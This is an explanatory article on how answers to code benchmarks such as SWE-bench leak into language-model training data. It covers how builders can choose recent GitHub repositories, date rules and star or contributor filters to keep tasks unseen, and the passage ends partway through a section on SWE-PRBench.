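# Selecting recent open-source repositories for code benchmarks that language models have not seen

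## How benchmark answers get into training data

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic check on the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and to track progress between models. They assume that a model works out its answers. But a model learns from a large collection of text and code, called its training data, and much of that code comes from the same public projects that supply the benchmark tasks. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's tasks, solutions or close copies of them. A contaminated score reflects both skill and recall, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

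Many benchmark builders respond by taking their tasks from recent code. They select GitHub projects by date, popularity, licence and number of contributors, and update the selection as new models appear. Whether this helps depends on how the answers get into the training data.

### From a bug fix to a benchmark task

An open-source project keeps its files in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every saved change. Each saved change is called a commit, and the full contents of the project at one commit are called a repository snapshot. The official line of commits is called the main or default branch. Anyone can copy a public repository to their own account, and this copy is called a fork.

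Users report bugs and request features by opening issues, which are numbered tickets. A developer who has written a fix opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the changes into the main branch. Most large projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and check the results. A careful developer adds a test for the bug along with the fix.

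In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into tasks. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They selected the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the relevant tests before and after applying each fix. They kept a pull request only if the project installed and ran without errors and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it (a fail-to-pass test). This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django.

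The model under test receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, a file listing lines to add and remove, and solves the task if all the required tests pass. The model does not see the reference patch, which is the change the developers made. That patch is usually small, and the median task calls for about 15 changed lines inside one function, in a project of roughly 1,900 files. Jimenez and colleagues dropped any comment posted on the issue after work on the fix began, to help keep the task from giving away the answer.

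That precaution applies only during testing and doesn't keep the answers out of training data. Maintainers had already merged all of these reference patches, which serve as the answers, into the public main branches of well-known projects.

### Why the corpora contain the fixes

Most companies do not disclose their training data, but a few large collections of code are public, and their documentation shows how such collections are built. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, started from the September 2023 version of an archive kept by Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. They took only the latest commit on the main branch of each GitHub repository. The successor collection, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, covers 224 million repositories, again with one snapshot of the newest commit for each. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*,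 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the collection runs to 7 August 2025 and does not include project history, issues or pull requests.

A training corpus that excludes pull requests can still contain the answers to a benchmark made from them, because repository snapshots include merged code. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, a function wrote the constant 1 into part of a matrix where it should have copied in the values of another matrix, named `right`. The reference patch replaces `1` with `right` on a single line. Every snapshot taken after the merge contains the corrected line, unless someone has since rewritten it. A model trained on such a snapshot has seen the answer without seeing the bug report or the patch, and nothing in the file records that the line was ever wrong.

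Corpus builders want the newest snapshot because a model trained on old code recommends functions that projects have since removed and lacks information about newer frameworks. The newest snapshot also contains the most fixes.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as contaminated if the training corpus includes the repository and the patch was in the code when the corpus was collected. If collection ran from C₀ to C₁ and the patch was in the code from P₀ to P₁, the second condition holds when the two periods overlap, that is, when P₀ ≤ C₁ and P₁ ≥ C₀. A fix merged in 2021 and still in place in September 2023 meets this condition for The Stack v2. A fix merged in December 2023 does not, but it does for The Stack v3 if it was still in place in August 2025. The same task can therefore be clean for one model and contaminated for a later one.

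Snapshots are not the only route:

- **Issues and pull requests.** For the StarCoder2 models, Lozhkov and colleagues also gathered GitHub issues and some 300 million pull requests, of which about 3.3 million survived filtering and sampling. They kept only 100 or so from any project that had more than 1,000 left after filtering, so for a project the size of Django the snapshot probably carried far more fixes than the pull requests did. More recent training mixes still draw on this material. *OctoLong* (2026) lists 2.3 million samples of issue reports and pull-request discussions beside its code.
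- **Reuse of one corpus in another.** The code in *Common Corpus* (2025), about 283 billion tokens (word fragments), comes from the first two versions of The Stack. Any fix that those versions contain can pass into models whose developers never collected anything from GitHub themselves.
- **Copies of the benchmark.** Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, found all 40 Python tasks of a small benchmark named QuixBugs in the training data of the original StarCoder model. Someone had put a copy of the benchmark on GitHub, and the corpus had taken it in like any other repository.

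### How much of the benchmarks the corpora contain

Wu and colleagues built BenchChecker to infer contamination from a model's text output and a project's public history. To validate it, they needed a corpus with known contents, so they checked six bug-fixing benchmarks directly against The Stack v2. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had reviewed by hand.

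| Benchmark | Language | Projects | Tasks | Projects in The Stack v2 | Patches in The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 12 | 500 | 100.0% | 78.9% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 17 | 500 | 100.0% | 67.0% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 34 | 170 | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java part) | Java | 9 | 128 | 100.0% | 62.4% |
| Defects4J | Java | 17 | 835 | 100.0% | 71.8% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 171 | 1,839 | 97.8% | 78.0% |

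The Stack v2 contained nearly every benchmark project, as expected, since benchmark builders prefer popular ones. The figures for patches are more informative. They imply that the answers to roughly 395 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were in a corpus that anyone could download. Later changes to a project do not reliably remove an old answer from the corpus. For about 3% of the Python tasks and 10 to 12% of the Java tasks, the patch was gone from the project's latest snapshot but remained elsewhere in the corpus. Wu and colleagues attribute this to forks and other outdated copies.

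Zhou and colleagues reported a much lower leakage rate for the same benchmark, finding that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified had leaked. They searched an earlier corpus for near-duplicates of the benchmark's own samples, meaning text that matches except for small edits. Such a search would not normally detect a corrected line inside a long source file, so 78.9% seems the better guide to whether the answer was available to the model.

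This count is only a guide, because The Stack v2 is one corpus and the leading companies may collect more or less than it contains. The count also leaves out issue texts, discussions and older commits, so it probably understates what a model could have been trained on. But a model may retain nothing of a line of code it was trained on, so showing that models do retain some of these answers takes a different kind of evidence.

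### What the models could reproduce

OpenAI published that evidence on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which criticises a benchmark OpenAI itself had created. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference patch and the tests, and it could vary its prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each model revealed. Another judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had supplied the answer, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

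All three models reproduced material from the benchmark, but the examples differ in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the identifier of a Django task. It returned details of the description word for word and the complete reference patch, down to the line numbers. A snapshot of Django's code does not link that identifier to that bug, so the model had most likely trained on the pull request or on a published copy of the benchmark.
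- **GPT-5.2** received the identifier of another Django task and a fragment of its description. It named the right class and method and produced the two added lines exactly. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, which is slightly generous, since the model put the lines above an existing check on the username and the developers had put them below it.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a short summary of an Astropy issue. It named the file and the method, quoted a comment from the code word for word, and recited the four lines of code that the fix deleted. Those lines were in Astropy before the fix, so a snapshot from before the fix could have taught them too. The example is good evidence that the model trained on Astropy and weaker evidence that it trained on the answer.

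OpenAI also described a case that it found without questioning the model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which Django's release notes record. Answers can therefore also enter training data through documentation, which a search for copied code would miss.

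The `edit_only` case is connected to the audit's other main finding, that many tasks had faulty tests. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can only be passed by a solution that defines a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names. Jimenez and colleagues had included a filter to remove such tasks, but this one evidently got through.

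Faults of this kind increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has memorized the fix can use the right name, whereas one that has never seen it can repair the bug correctly and still fail. About 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark, are faulty, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, left less than a fifth of the tasks unsolved. Further gains by the highest-scoring models could therefore come largely from exposure to the answers.

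In its February audit, OpenAI questioned models from three companies and showed that contamination from SWE-bench Verified had reached them. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark on which the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, with no complete patch reproduced. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. The February audit gave examples but did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so it doesn't show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

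Benchmark builders cannot control which repositories a company collects, and they should probably assume that famous projects are in the training data, but they can choose code by its age. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing, so a fix written later cannot be in any snapshot, pull request or release note that the model trained on. Jimenez and colleagues suggested using newer code in 2023, noting that their method could keep producing tasks from issues newer than any given model. Other builders have since extended the idea to whole projects that did not exist when training ended. The argument is sound if the cutoff is known and the code is as new as it looks, but companies do not always state their cutoffs precisely, and a project on GitHub has several dates that can differ by years.

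## Choosing which date must fall after the training cutoff

A benchmark builder who wants only code written after the cutoff has to decide which date to use. GitHub records dates for the whole project, and Git, the program that stores the project's history, records two dates for every commit. Many of these dates can fall after the cutoff even when the answer to a task was written before it.

In an invented example, a user reports a bug on 12 January 2025 in a library that has been on GitHub since 2018. A developer writes a fix on 20 February, opens a pull request on 10 March and reworks the commits in June, and the maintainers merge the fix on 20 June. The model under test has a training cutoff of 30 April. The pull request made the fix public seven weeks before the cutoff, although the merge came seven weeks after it.

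### What each date guarantees

The update date is the weakest choice. It can show that a project is still active, but it gives almost no protection against contamination, because any change after the cutoff gives the whole repository a new update date. Suppose developers have changed 2,000 of a project's 100,000 lines of code since the cutoff. A randomly drawn line is then 98% likely to be old, so a builder who made 50 line-completion tasks from random lines should expect only one new answer, and even that might be an old line with a renamed variable. Large, long-lived projects are updated almost every day, so they pass this test, and training corpora are especially likely to contain them.

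A creation date after the cutoff is much better, because no snapshot of the repository can exist from before the cutoff. The builder can therefore take tasks from any file, including files unchanged since the first day. But the files may be older than the repository. Developers move projects to GitHub from other hosts, split components out of larger projects and paste in code from elsewhere. GitHub's documentation also lists a command that creates a new repository with the same files and folders as an existing template.

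If a bug-fixing task uses an issue opened after the cutoff, the model cannot have trained on the report or the discussion below it, and the fix usually came later still. Sometimes the fix is older than the issue, because maintainers wrote it first and opened the issue for the record, or because another version of the project already had it. If the issue is older than the cutoff, the model may have trained on the description and on any solution that a commenter proposed.

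The merge date shows only when the fix reached the main branch. This fix was merged on 20 June, so it was not in the main branch on 30 April and cannot have entered a corpus through a snapshot of that branch. It could still have entered through the developer's fork or, since some corpora include pull requests, through the pull request, which was public from 10 March. The date the developer opened the pull request is therefore a better choice than the merge date, and using it takes the builder no extra work because GitHub records both.

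Some benchmarks ask a model to write a whole function from a description. These tasks often have no issue or pull request that could supply a date, so the relevant date is when a commit introduced the function. This date is more closely tied to the answer than any other on this list, but it is easy to pick the wrong commit. The latest commit to touch a function may have changed only one line out of thirty. A commit that moves a function to another file looks like a deletion in the old file and a new function in the other.

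### What GitHub's and Git's date fields record

GitHub's documentation defines three dates for a repository. `createdAt` is when the repository was created, `pushedAt` is when commits were last pushed (uploaded to GitHub), and `updatedAt` is when the repository was last updated. An older interface spells them `created_at`, `pushed_at` and `updated_at`. All three can mislead someone building a benchmark.

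- `createdAt` belongs to the repository and not to its contents. A fork of a ten-year-old project has a new creation date. GitHub marks forks, mirrors (automatic copies of a repository kept elsewhere) and repositories made from templates, so a builder can exclude them, and its search leaves forks out by default. A copy that someone uploads by hand has no such mark. If the first commits are much older than `createdAt`, the project probably came from somewhere else.
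- `pushedAt` moves with a push to any branch. According to GitHub's *Searching for repositories*, the matching search term, `pushed`, goes by the most recent commit on any branch. An experiment on a side branch can therefore make a project look recent when its main branch has not changed for a year. A push can also upload commits that a developer made months earlier.
- `updatedAt` can move when no code has changed at all. The blog post *"created_at", "updated_at", and "pushed_at"* (2024) quotes an explanation by Ivan Zuzak on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which notes that a change to the repository may be something other than a commit. In the post's own example, the two fields differ by four seconds, and both are almost two years later than the creation date.

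In its search guide, GitHub recommends `pushed` for finding when a repository was "last updated". A benchmark builder who reports choosing projects "updated since May" could therefore mean either field, and should name the one used.

Each Git commit has an author date and a committer date. The handbook *Pro Git*, as quoted in the online discussion *The difference between author and committer*, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two dates usually match, but several everyday operations update only the committer date. *Changing Git History Author and Syncing CommitDate*, a guide to editing a project's history, lists three: rebasing (replaying commits on top of newer code), cherry-picking (copying a commit to another branch) and amending (editing the latest commit). In the invented case, the developer's rework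 in June would give the February fix a June committer date.

This is easy to miss because `git log` prints only the author date by default, while its `--since` and `--until` filters use the committer date, as *Changing the Timestamp of a Previous Git Commit* points out. A search for commits since 1 May would therefore return the February fix and print a February date beside it. The option `--format=fuller` prints both dates.

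Developers can also set these dates themselves. Wood (2020) extended an option that copies the author date into the committer date when someone rebases. Haugsbakk, in *doc: warn against --committer-date-is-author-date*, later added a warning to Git's documentation and wrote that nobody had yet found a use for the option when rebasing. The option is fairly harmless for a benchmark builder, since it makes rewritten commits look older and at worst excludes some usable tasks. Imports are more of a worry, because someone who imports an old project can give every commit today's date. *Lessons of History*, a chapter of a Git tutorial, shows how to create a whole project history from a text file, and its sample commit is dated 1 January 1970, decades before Git existed.

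A cautious benchmark builder would use the earlier of a commit's two dates. For issues and pull requests, the times that GitHub's servers assign seem safer, because a developer's computer doesn't set them. If someone pastes an old file into a new commit, both dates are new, so neither precaution helps and only a comparison with older code can reveal the copying.

### Three date rules in practice

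Benchmark builders have applied date rules to pull requests, repositories and commits, and the results differ in how much old material they let through.

*The GitHub Recent Bugs Dataset for Evaluating LLM-based Debugging Applications* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2023) selected bugs by the date their pull requests were opened. It collected pull requests from well-known Java projects, including the 100 with the most GitHub stars, that were opened after September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each pull request had to refer to a bug report and add or change a test. After automatic and manual checks, 76 bugs from 16 projects remained. An earlier version of the dataset, in *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022), used the same rule with a cutoff of July 2021, when the training data of OpenAI's Codex model ended. It gathered 581 pull requests,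 which yielded 31 reproducible bugs.

The GHRB dataset does not exclude old projects. Lee and colleagues compared its oldest tests with the training data of the original StarCoder model. No test reached the 90% overlap that they treated as a sign of leakage, whereas 35% of the tests in the older benchmark Defects4J did. The highest overlap in GHRB was 66%, and they considered some overlap inevitable because the projects existed before September 2021, which seems right. Under this kind of rule, the fix is new, but the model may know the surrounding code well. The bug report may also be older than the pull request, since the rule does not restrict the report's date. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, two later benchmarks that keep adding tasks, also date individual tasks rather than whole projects.

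The second rule uses the repository's creation date. *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository* (Deshpande et al., 2024) introduces RepoClassBench, in which a model writes a complete class (a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it) inside an existing project. A creation date suits this task because any class in a new repository can be used, whereas a class can run to hundreds of lines and few pull requests contain a whole new one with tests. RepoBench, a benchmark for code completion, also uses creation dates.

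RepoClassBench mixes new and older repositories. It has 130 Java classes from 10 projects, 97 Python classes from 10 projects and 60 C# classes from one project. Deshpande and colleagues looked for popular repositories created after September 2021 only for the Python part, and they combined these with older projects from SWE-bench. The Java projects came from an existing dataset. For repositories available before the cutoff, the researchers renamed most symbols, such as functions and variables, so that a model could not simply recite the original text. Renaming probably makes word-for-word recall less useful, but it leaves the structure and logic of the code in place, so a model that has learned how a class works may still benefit.

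*CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) required each repository to have at least one commit in the three months before May 2025, and took functions only from commits made between May and September 2025. Only the second condition protects against contamination. The first is an update date, which Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat as a sign of active maintenance and modern coding practice. They describe the window for functions once as running from May and once as starting after May, and the difference matters for any model with a cutoff close to that month.

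The resulting problems are "provably unseen", as Zhang and colleagues call them, only if the functions themselves are new, and a new commit can contain an old function. The initial pool for Python held about 1.17 million functions from 220 repositories, or roughly 5,300 per repository for a window of about four or five months. Few projects write new functions at that rate. Zhang and colleagues refer to "recently updated functions", and many were probably old functions with small changes, or unchanged functions in files that a recent commit had touched. After filtering, 411 Python tasks remained, and the published description doesn't show how many of those functions first appeared after the cutoff.

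No date rule can exclude new implementations of old algorithms. Their task list, for example, includes functions named `binary_search`, which finds an item in a sorted list, and `levenshtein`, which counts the edits that turn one word into another. Textbooks have covered both for decades, so even if a developer wrote one of these functions in June 2025, a model trained years earlier would have seen many versions of it.

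### Estimating a cutoff that the company has not disclosed

A model's training cutoff can be just as uncertain as a repository's date. Wu and colleagues note that developers usually disclose cutoffs, or outsiders can estimate them from release dates. The three ways to make this estimate carry different risks.

The simplest option is to use the model's release date as the cutoff. A model cannot have trained on code written after its release, so this is the only estimate that is certain not to be too early. However, it is wasteful because it excludes any tasks created between the end of the training data and the release. If that gap is eight months, a benchmark builder who collects 50 tasks a month discards 400 that the model has not seen. A newly released model may also have no eligible tasks.

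A builder can recover some of these tasks by guessing a fixed gap, for example that training data ends six months before release. If the company was still collecting code three months before release, the benchmark will include three months of exposed tasks, and the builder can't tell from the results. A more careful builder would use the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the company's other models with known cutoffs.

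The third way is to test what the model knows. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a method that doesn't require access to the training data. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured a model's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well, then dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of measurements and averaged the rest. They call the month with the lowest average the effective cutoff, because the model best matches that month's versions of the articles.

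For three models trained on the Pile dataset, the method found March 2020, the exact date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. For other models, the result was years too early. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents predated 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new editions contain a lot of old material. The usual steps for removing duplicates had also missed many near-identical copies.

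This finding is useful for getting up-to-date answers from a model, but a benchmark builder should be careful with it. Contamination depends on the date of the latest training text, while an effective cutoff indicates when most of the text dates from. A builder who took mid-2019 as RedPajama's cutoff would accept more than three years of material that the model could have seen.

A second experiment by Cheng and colleagues is closer to what a benchmark builder needs. They grouped New York Times articles by month of publication, 500 per month. Unlike Wikipedia pages, these articles have no series of earlier versions to confuse the result. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity began to rise early that year, about when the data stopped. Cheng and colleagues did not test code, but a builder could try the same method by grouping functions by the month of the commit that introduced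 them.

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, but many commercial models return only text. A benchmark builder can instead ask these models about dated facts, such as the new features in a particular software release. If a model gives a detailed, correct answer about something that happened after its supposed cutoff, and could not have searched the web or guessed, the cutoff is later than supposed. A wrong answer is only weak evidence of an earlier cutoff, because models retain only part of what they train on.

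### Later training rounds and updated versions

Companies train models in several rounds. The first and largest uses a broad collection of text and code. In later rounds, the model may train on selected examples of good answers, or on tasks with a reward for each one it solves. Tasks made from GitHub pull requests suit reward-based training well because their tests provide the reward automatically. A company could run such a round on much newer code, months after it finished collecting data for the first round.

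A published cutoff may describe only the first round of training. A benchmark needs the latest date across all rounds, so if a model's main corpus ends in January and its practice tasks run to May, its cutoff is in May. If the company gives a single date without explaining what it covers, the model's release date is the safer choice. It is hard to judge from outside how often the published cutoff differs from the latest date in the training data.

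Updates cause a similar problem because a company can replace a model and keep its name, or offer a general name that always leads to the newest version. Every version that has had further training needs its own cutoff. Builders should record the exact version they tested and the test date, and treat an unexplained update as a new release. A claim that a benchmark is clean also applies only to particular model versions. Lee and colleagues could reasonably call GHRB safe for the OpenAI models of 2023 with a September 2021 cutoff, but the training data of a model trained on material from 2024 could include all 76 of its fixes.

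### Which tasks are eligible for which model

With both dates in hand, the rule itself is short. If *d* is the task date, *c* the model's training cutoff and *m* a safety margin, the task is eligible for that model when

*d* > *c* + *m*.

The margin allows for small errors, such as a cutoff that the company has rounded to the nearest month or a fix that circulated for a few days before its recorded date, but it cannot make up for a badly chosen *d*. In the invented example, the merge date of 20 June passes even with a one-month margin after the 30 April cutoff, although the fix was public in March. The pull request date, 10 March, correctly rules the task out. For bug-fixing tasks, the date the pull request was opened is probably the latest that a builder should accept as *d*. The issue date is better if it leaves enough tasks, since it also ensures that the issue description was written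 after the cutoff.

Whether a task is eligible depends on the model being tested, so one benchmark can contain a different set of eligible tasks for each model. Suppose a builder collects 50 tasks a month from January to December, 600 in all, and tests three models with a one-month margin.

| Training cutoff | Months with eligible tasks | Eligible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | March to December | 500 |
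| End of May | July to December | 300 |
| End of August | October to December | 150 |

Only the 150 tasks from October to December are eligible for all three models. A fair comparison should use those 150, because tasks from March may be easier or harder than those from November. The newest model limits the common set to this size, and dropping it would double the set to 300.

A longer margin gives more protection against an uncertain cutoff, but it can leave too few tasks to tell similar models apart. With no margin, the common set would hold 200 tasks, and with a three-month margin it would hold only the 50 from December. If a model solves about half of its tasks, the 95% confidence interval on its score is roughly ±8 percentage points with 150 tasks and ±14 with 50.

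## Stars, contributors and activity: quality filters that can raise exposure

Most new GitHub repositories would make poor test material. In *Who Do You Think You Are?* (2025), which describes 36,226 repositories of research software, the most common repository had one developer, three commits and an age of 50 days. A project like that probably has no tests, so a benchmark builder could not check a model's answers. Builders therefore filter for quality as well as date, usually by stars and recent activity and occasionally by the number of contributors. These filters favour well-known projects, whose code a model is more likely to have seen.

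### What each filter stands in for

Any GitHub user can star a repository with one click, as a bookmark or a sign of appreciation, so a star count measures attention. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, review earlier research in which star counts correlated only moderately with actual use and did not predict a project's importance or sustainability. They think people still rely on stars because there is no obvious alternative.

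GitHub's contributor count is the number of usernames that have made at least one commit. If a project has several contributors, someone other than the author has probably read the code. But the count doesn't measure code review, since contributors can add files without looking at one another's work.

Recent activity suggests that the project still builds, meaning it installs and runs with current versions of its dependencies. This evidence is also indirect, because a commit that corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation counts as activity, and a finished library may work perfectly after two years without commits.

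None of these figures measures exposure to training. A low star count doesn't show that a training corpus left a project out. He et al. worked with records of 331 million repositories and 326 million stars, about one star per repository. At that rate, nearly all of the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 must have few stars or none.

### Thresholds in published benchmarks

Benchmark builders set these filters at very different levels. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, applies the SWE-bench method to seven languages other than Python. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues) automates the method across 11 languages. *AInsteinBench* (2025) takes its tasks from scientific software, and *YABLoCo* (Valeev, Garaev and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing functions for very large C and C++ projects. *Long Code Arena* (2024) is a set of six benchmarks, mostly in Python, and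 *Longtail-SWE* (2026) covers less-used languages.

| Benchmark | Popularity rule | Activity and other rules | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | Over 500 stars | Six months of active maintenance, automated tests, latest commit builds | Popularity, practical usability, reproducible tests |
| *SWE-Bench++* | Over 100 stars | Recent commits, over 10,000 lines, recognisable test framework | Community adoption, substantial complexity |
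| *AInsteinBench* | Standard software in its field (no number) | Active discussion and review, regular releases, unit tests | Practical relevance, scientific trust, reliable evaluation |
| *YABLoCo* | Among the most-starred C and C++ projects | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Popular code assumed to be readable |
| *CODE2BENCH* | At least 500 stars | A commit in the previous three months | "Community validation", modern coding practice |
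| *Long Code Arena* | At least 10 stars | At least 10 contributors, 10 issues, 1,000 commits and 10,000 lines; a commit after 1 June 2023 | Data quality |
| *Longtail-SWE* | At least 10 stars | Update on or after 1 January 2026 | None given for the thresholds |

The star minimum is only a rough guide to how famous the chosen projects will be. *Multi-SWE-bench* requires 500 stars, but it also gave priority to repositories recommended in Google search results for terms such as "high-quality" and "popular". Many programmers would recognise the 39 projects it chose. Three of them, GitHub's command-line tool and the web-development projects Svelte and Material UI, supply 843 of the 1,632 tasks. Projects that are often recommended on web pages are also often quoted and explained there, so this extra rule probably raised exposure more than the star minimum did.

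*AInsteinBench* goes further in the same direction by using six established tools in their fields, such as RDKit for chemistry and Qiskit for quantum computing. This suits a benchmark meant to represent real scientific work, but another team would find the selection hard to repeat without numeric thresholds. Valeev and colleagues chose the compiler project LLVM, the physics engine Bullet, the security library OpenSSL and the database Redis, and noted that two of the four are in The Stack.

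*SWE-Bench++* separates quality from contamination most cleanly. Wang and colleagues use stars only as evidence of adoption, and they address contamination by letting users filter tasks by pull request date. Their lower star minimum also admits many more projects. The first release draws on 3,971 repositories, although automation accounts for much of that number.

### Minimum contributor counts are rare

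Of the benchmarks in the table, only *Long Code Arena* sets a minimum number of contributors. It requires at least ten, and this rule and its other filters together left 4,343 repositories. Such minimums are more common in studies that analyse GitHub projects without testing models on them. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) requires at least two contributors. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of code review, requires at least 100 for one of its two groups of projects, as a sign of a broad community.

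Convenience may be part of the reason. *SIEVE* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) presents a tool that builds code collections from GitHub. The tool sends the language, creation date and star minimum to GitHub's search, but has to check each repository's contributor count afterwards. The default minimum is one contributor, which excludes almost nothing, and an optional filter drops projects with fewer than two.

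Even a minimum of two contributors would remove 15,405 of the 36,226 repositories, or 43%, in the research-software collection. Many were surely abandoned experiments, but the rule would also remove a well-tested library that one careful person maintains. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which examines software for connecting AI models to outside tools, avoids this by accepting any repository with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Requiring all three would have left only 3,703 repositories and removed single-maintainer projects with plenty of stars and commits. Accepting any one of the three seems a better use of contributor counts than a strict minimum.

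### Popularity and exposure in the 2023 natural experiment

Popular code is more likely to end up in training data because developers fork it, paste parts of it into their own projects, and discuss it in tutorials and on question-and-answer sites. The training data may then contain many copies of the same passage, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

The best evidence that this affects scores comes from programming puzzles. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues studied problems from two long-running websites: Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, which sets mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. Both sites kept publishing problems after the September 2021 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers called this a natural experiment because the cutoff divided the problems without their intervention.

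For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. This count, which they called GitHub Presence, measures how widely people had posted about a problem and does not include stars. They then used regression to relate the count to the models' pass rates, controlling for each problem's official difficulty rating and allowing the relationship to differ before and after the cutoff. The pass rate for Codeforces was the share of test cases that the model's program passed, while for Project Euler the model had to give the final answer.

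Models did better on pre-cutoff problems that had more mentions. The effect sizes are changes in the odds of passing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions.

| Model | Codeforces | Project Euler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +4.5% | +47.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.5% | +27.7% |

If the logarithm is natural, a hundredfold increase in mentions multiplies GPT-4's odds by about 1.2 on Codeforces and by about 6 on Project Euler. A Codeforces pass rate of 37%, GPT-4's average before the cutoff, would rise to about 42%. On Project Euler, a pass rate of 10% would rise to about 40%. The difference makes sense because Project Euler answers are single numbers, which a model can recall far more easily than the complete programs Codeforces requires.

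After the cutoff, GPT-4 showed no relationship between mentions and success on Codeforces, and its average pass rate fell to 16%. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings that could explain the fall. If popular problems were easier in some way that the ratings missed, their advantage should have persisted after the cutoff, so its disappearance suggests contamination.

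The evidence has several weaknesses, though:

- **Project Euler after the cutoff.** Only 73 problems were newer than the cutoff and the models solved none of them, so there was no variation in success for mentions to explain. The disappearance of the relationship rests on Codeforces.
- **Uncertainty between models.** Only for GPT-4 were the estimates before and after the cutoff clearly apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept a weak relationship after the cutoff, which Roberts and colleagues suggest could come from later training on newer problems.
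- **Less time to spread.** People had had less time to post about the newest problems. A narrower range of counts makes any relationship harder to detect.
- **Recall of other details.** Models were no better at reproducing the titles of widely posted problems, and were worse at reproducing their topic labels. Simple memorisation of whole web pages would predict the opposite.

The effect probably has the same direction for repositories, but not the same size. People post puzzle solutions under the puzzle's name, whereas a bug fix in a fork has no label connecting it to the bug. Stars also measure copying less closely than a direct count of mentions does.

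If a fix is newer than everything in a model's training data, the popularity of its project cannot have exposed it, and a high star minimum does little harm beyond making the surrounding code more familiar to the model. A high minimum does more harm when the date rule fails, so benchmark builders who choose popular projects should leave a longer gap between the training cutoff and the earliest fix they accept. They should also expect the tasks to become outdated quickly, since a popular project's fixes spread soon after the merge and may reach the next model by several routes.

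Near-duplicate code within a project can matter as much as the project's popularity. Valeev and colleagues measured how often a model's function exactly matched the original. GPT-4's functions matched in 16.4% of attempts on Bullet, but in at most 1.2% on LLVM, OpenSSL and Redis. All four projects are highly starred, so a star filter would not have distinguished Bullet from the others. Bullet contained several near-identical functions that differed only in a data type, and the researchers suspect that deduplication left some of these copies in the training data.

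### Penalising stars: SWE-PRBench

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) treats a high star count as a disadvantage. The benchmark has 350 pull requests and tests whether models can find the problems that human reviewers raised. Kumar scored each candidate repository out of 100 and excluded those below 60. Up to 30 points depended on the share of substantive human review comments, 25 on recently merged pull requests, 20 on tests, 15 on the monthly volume of pull requests and 10 on a low star count.

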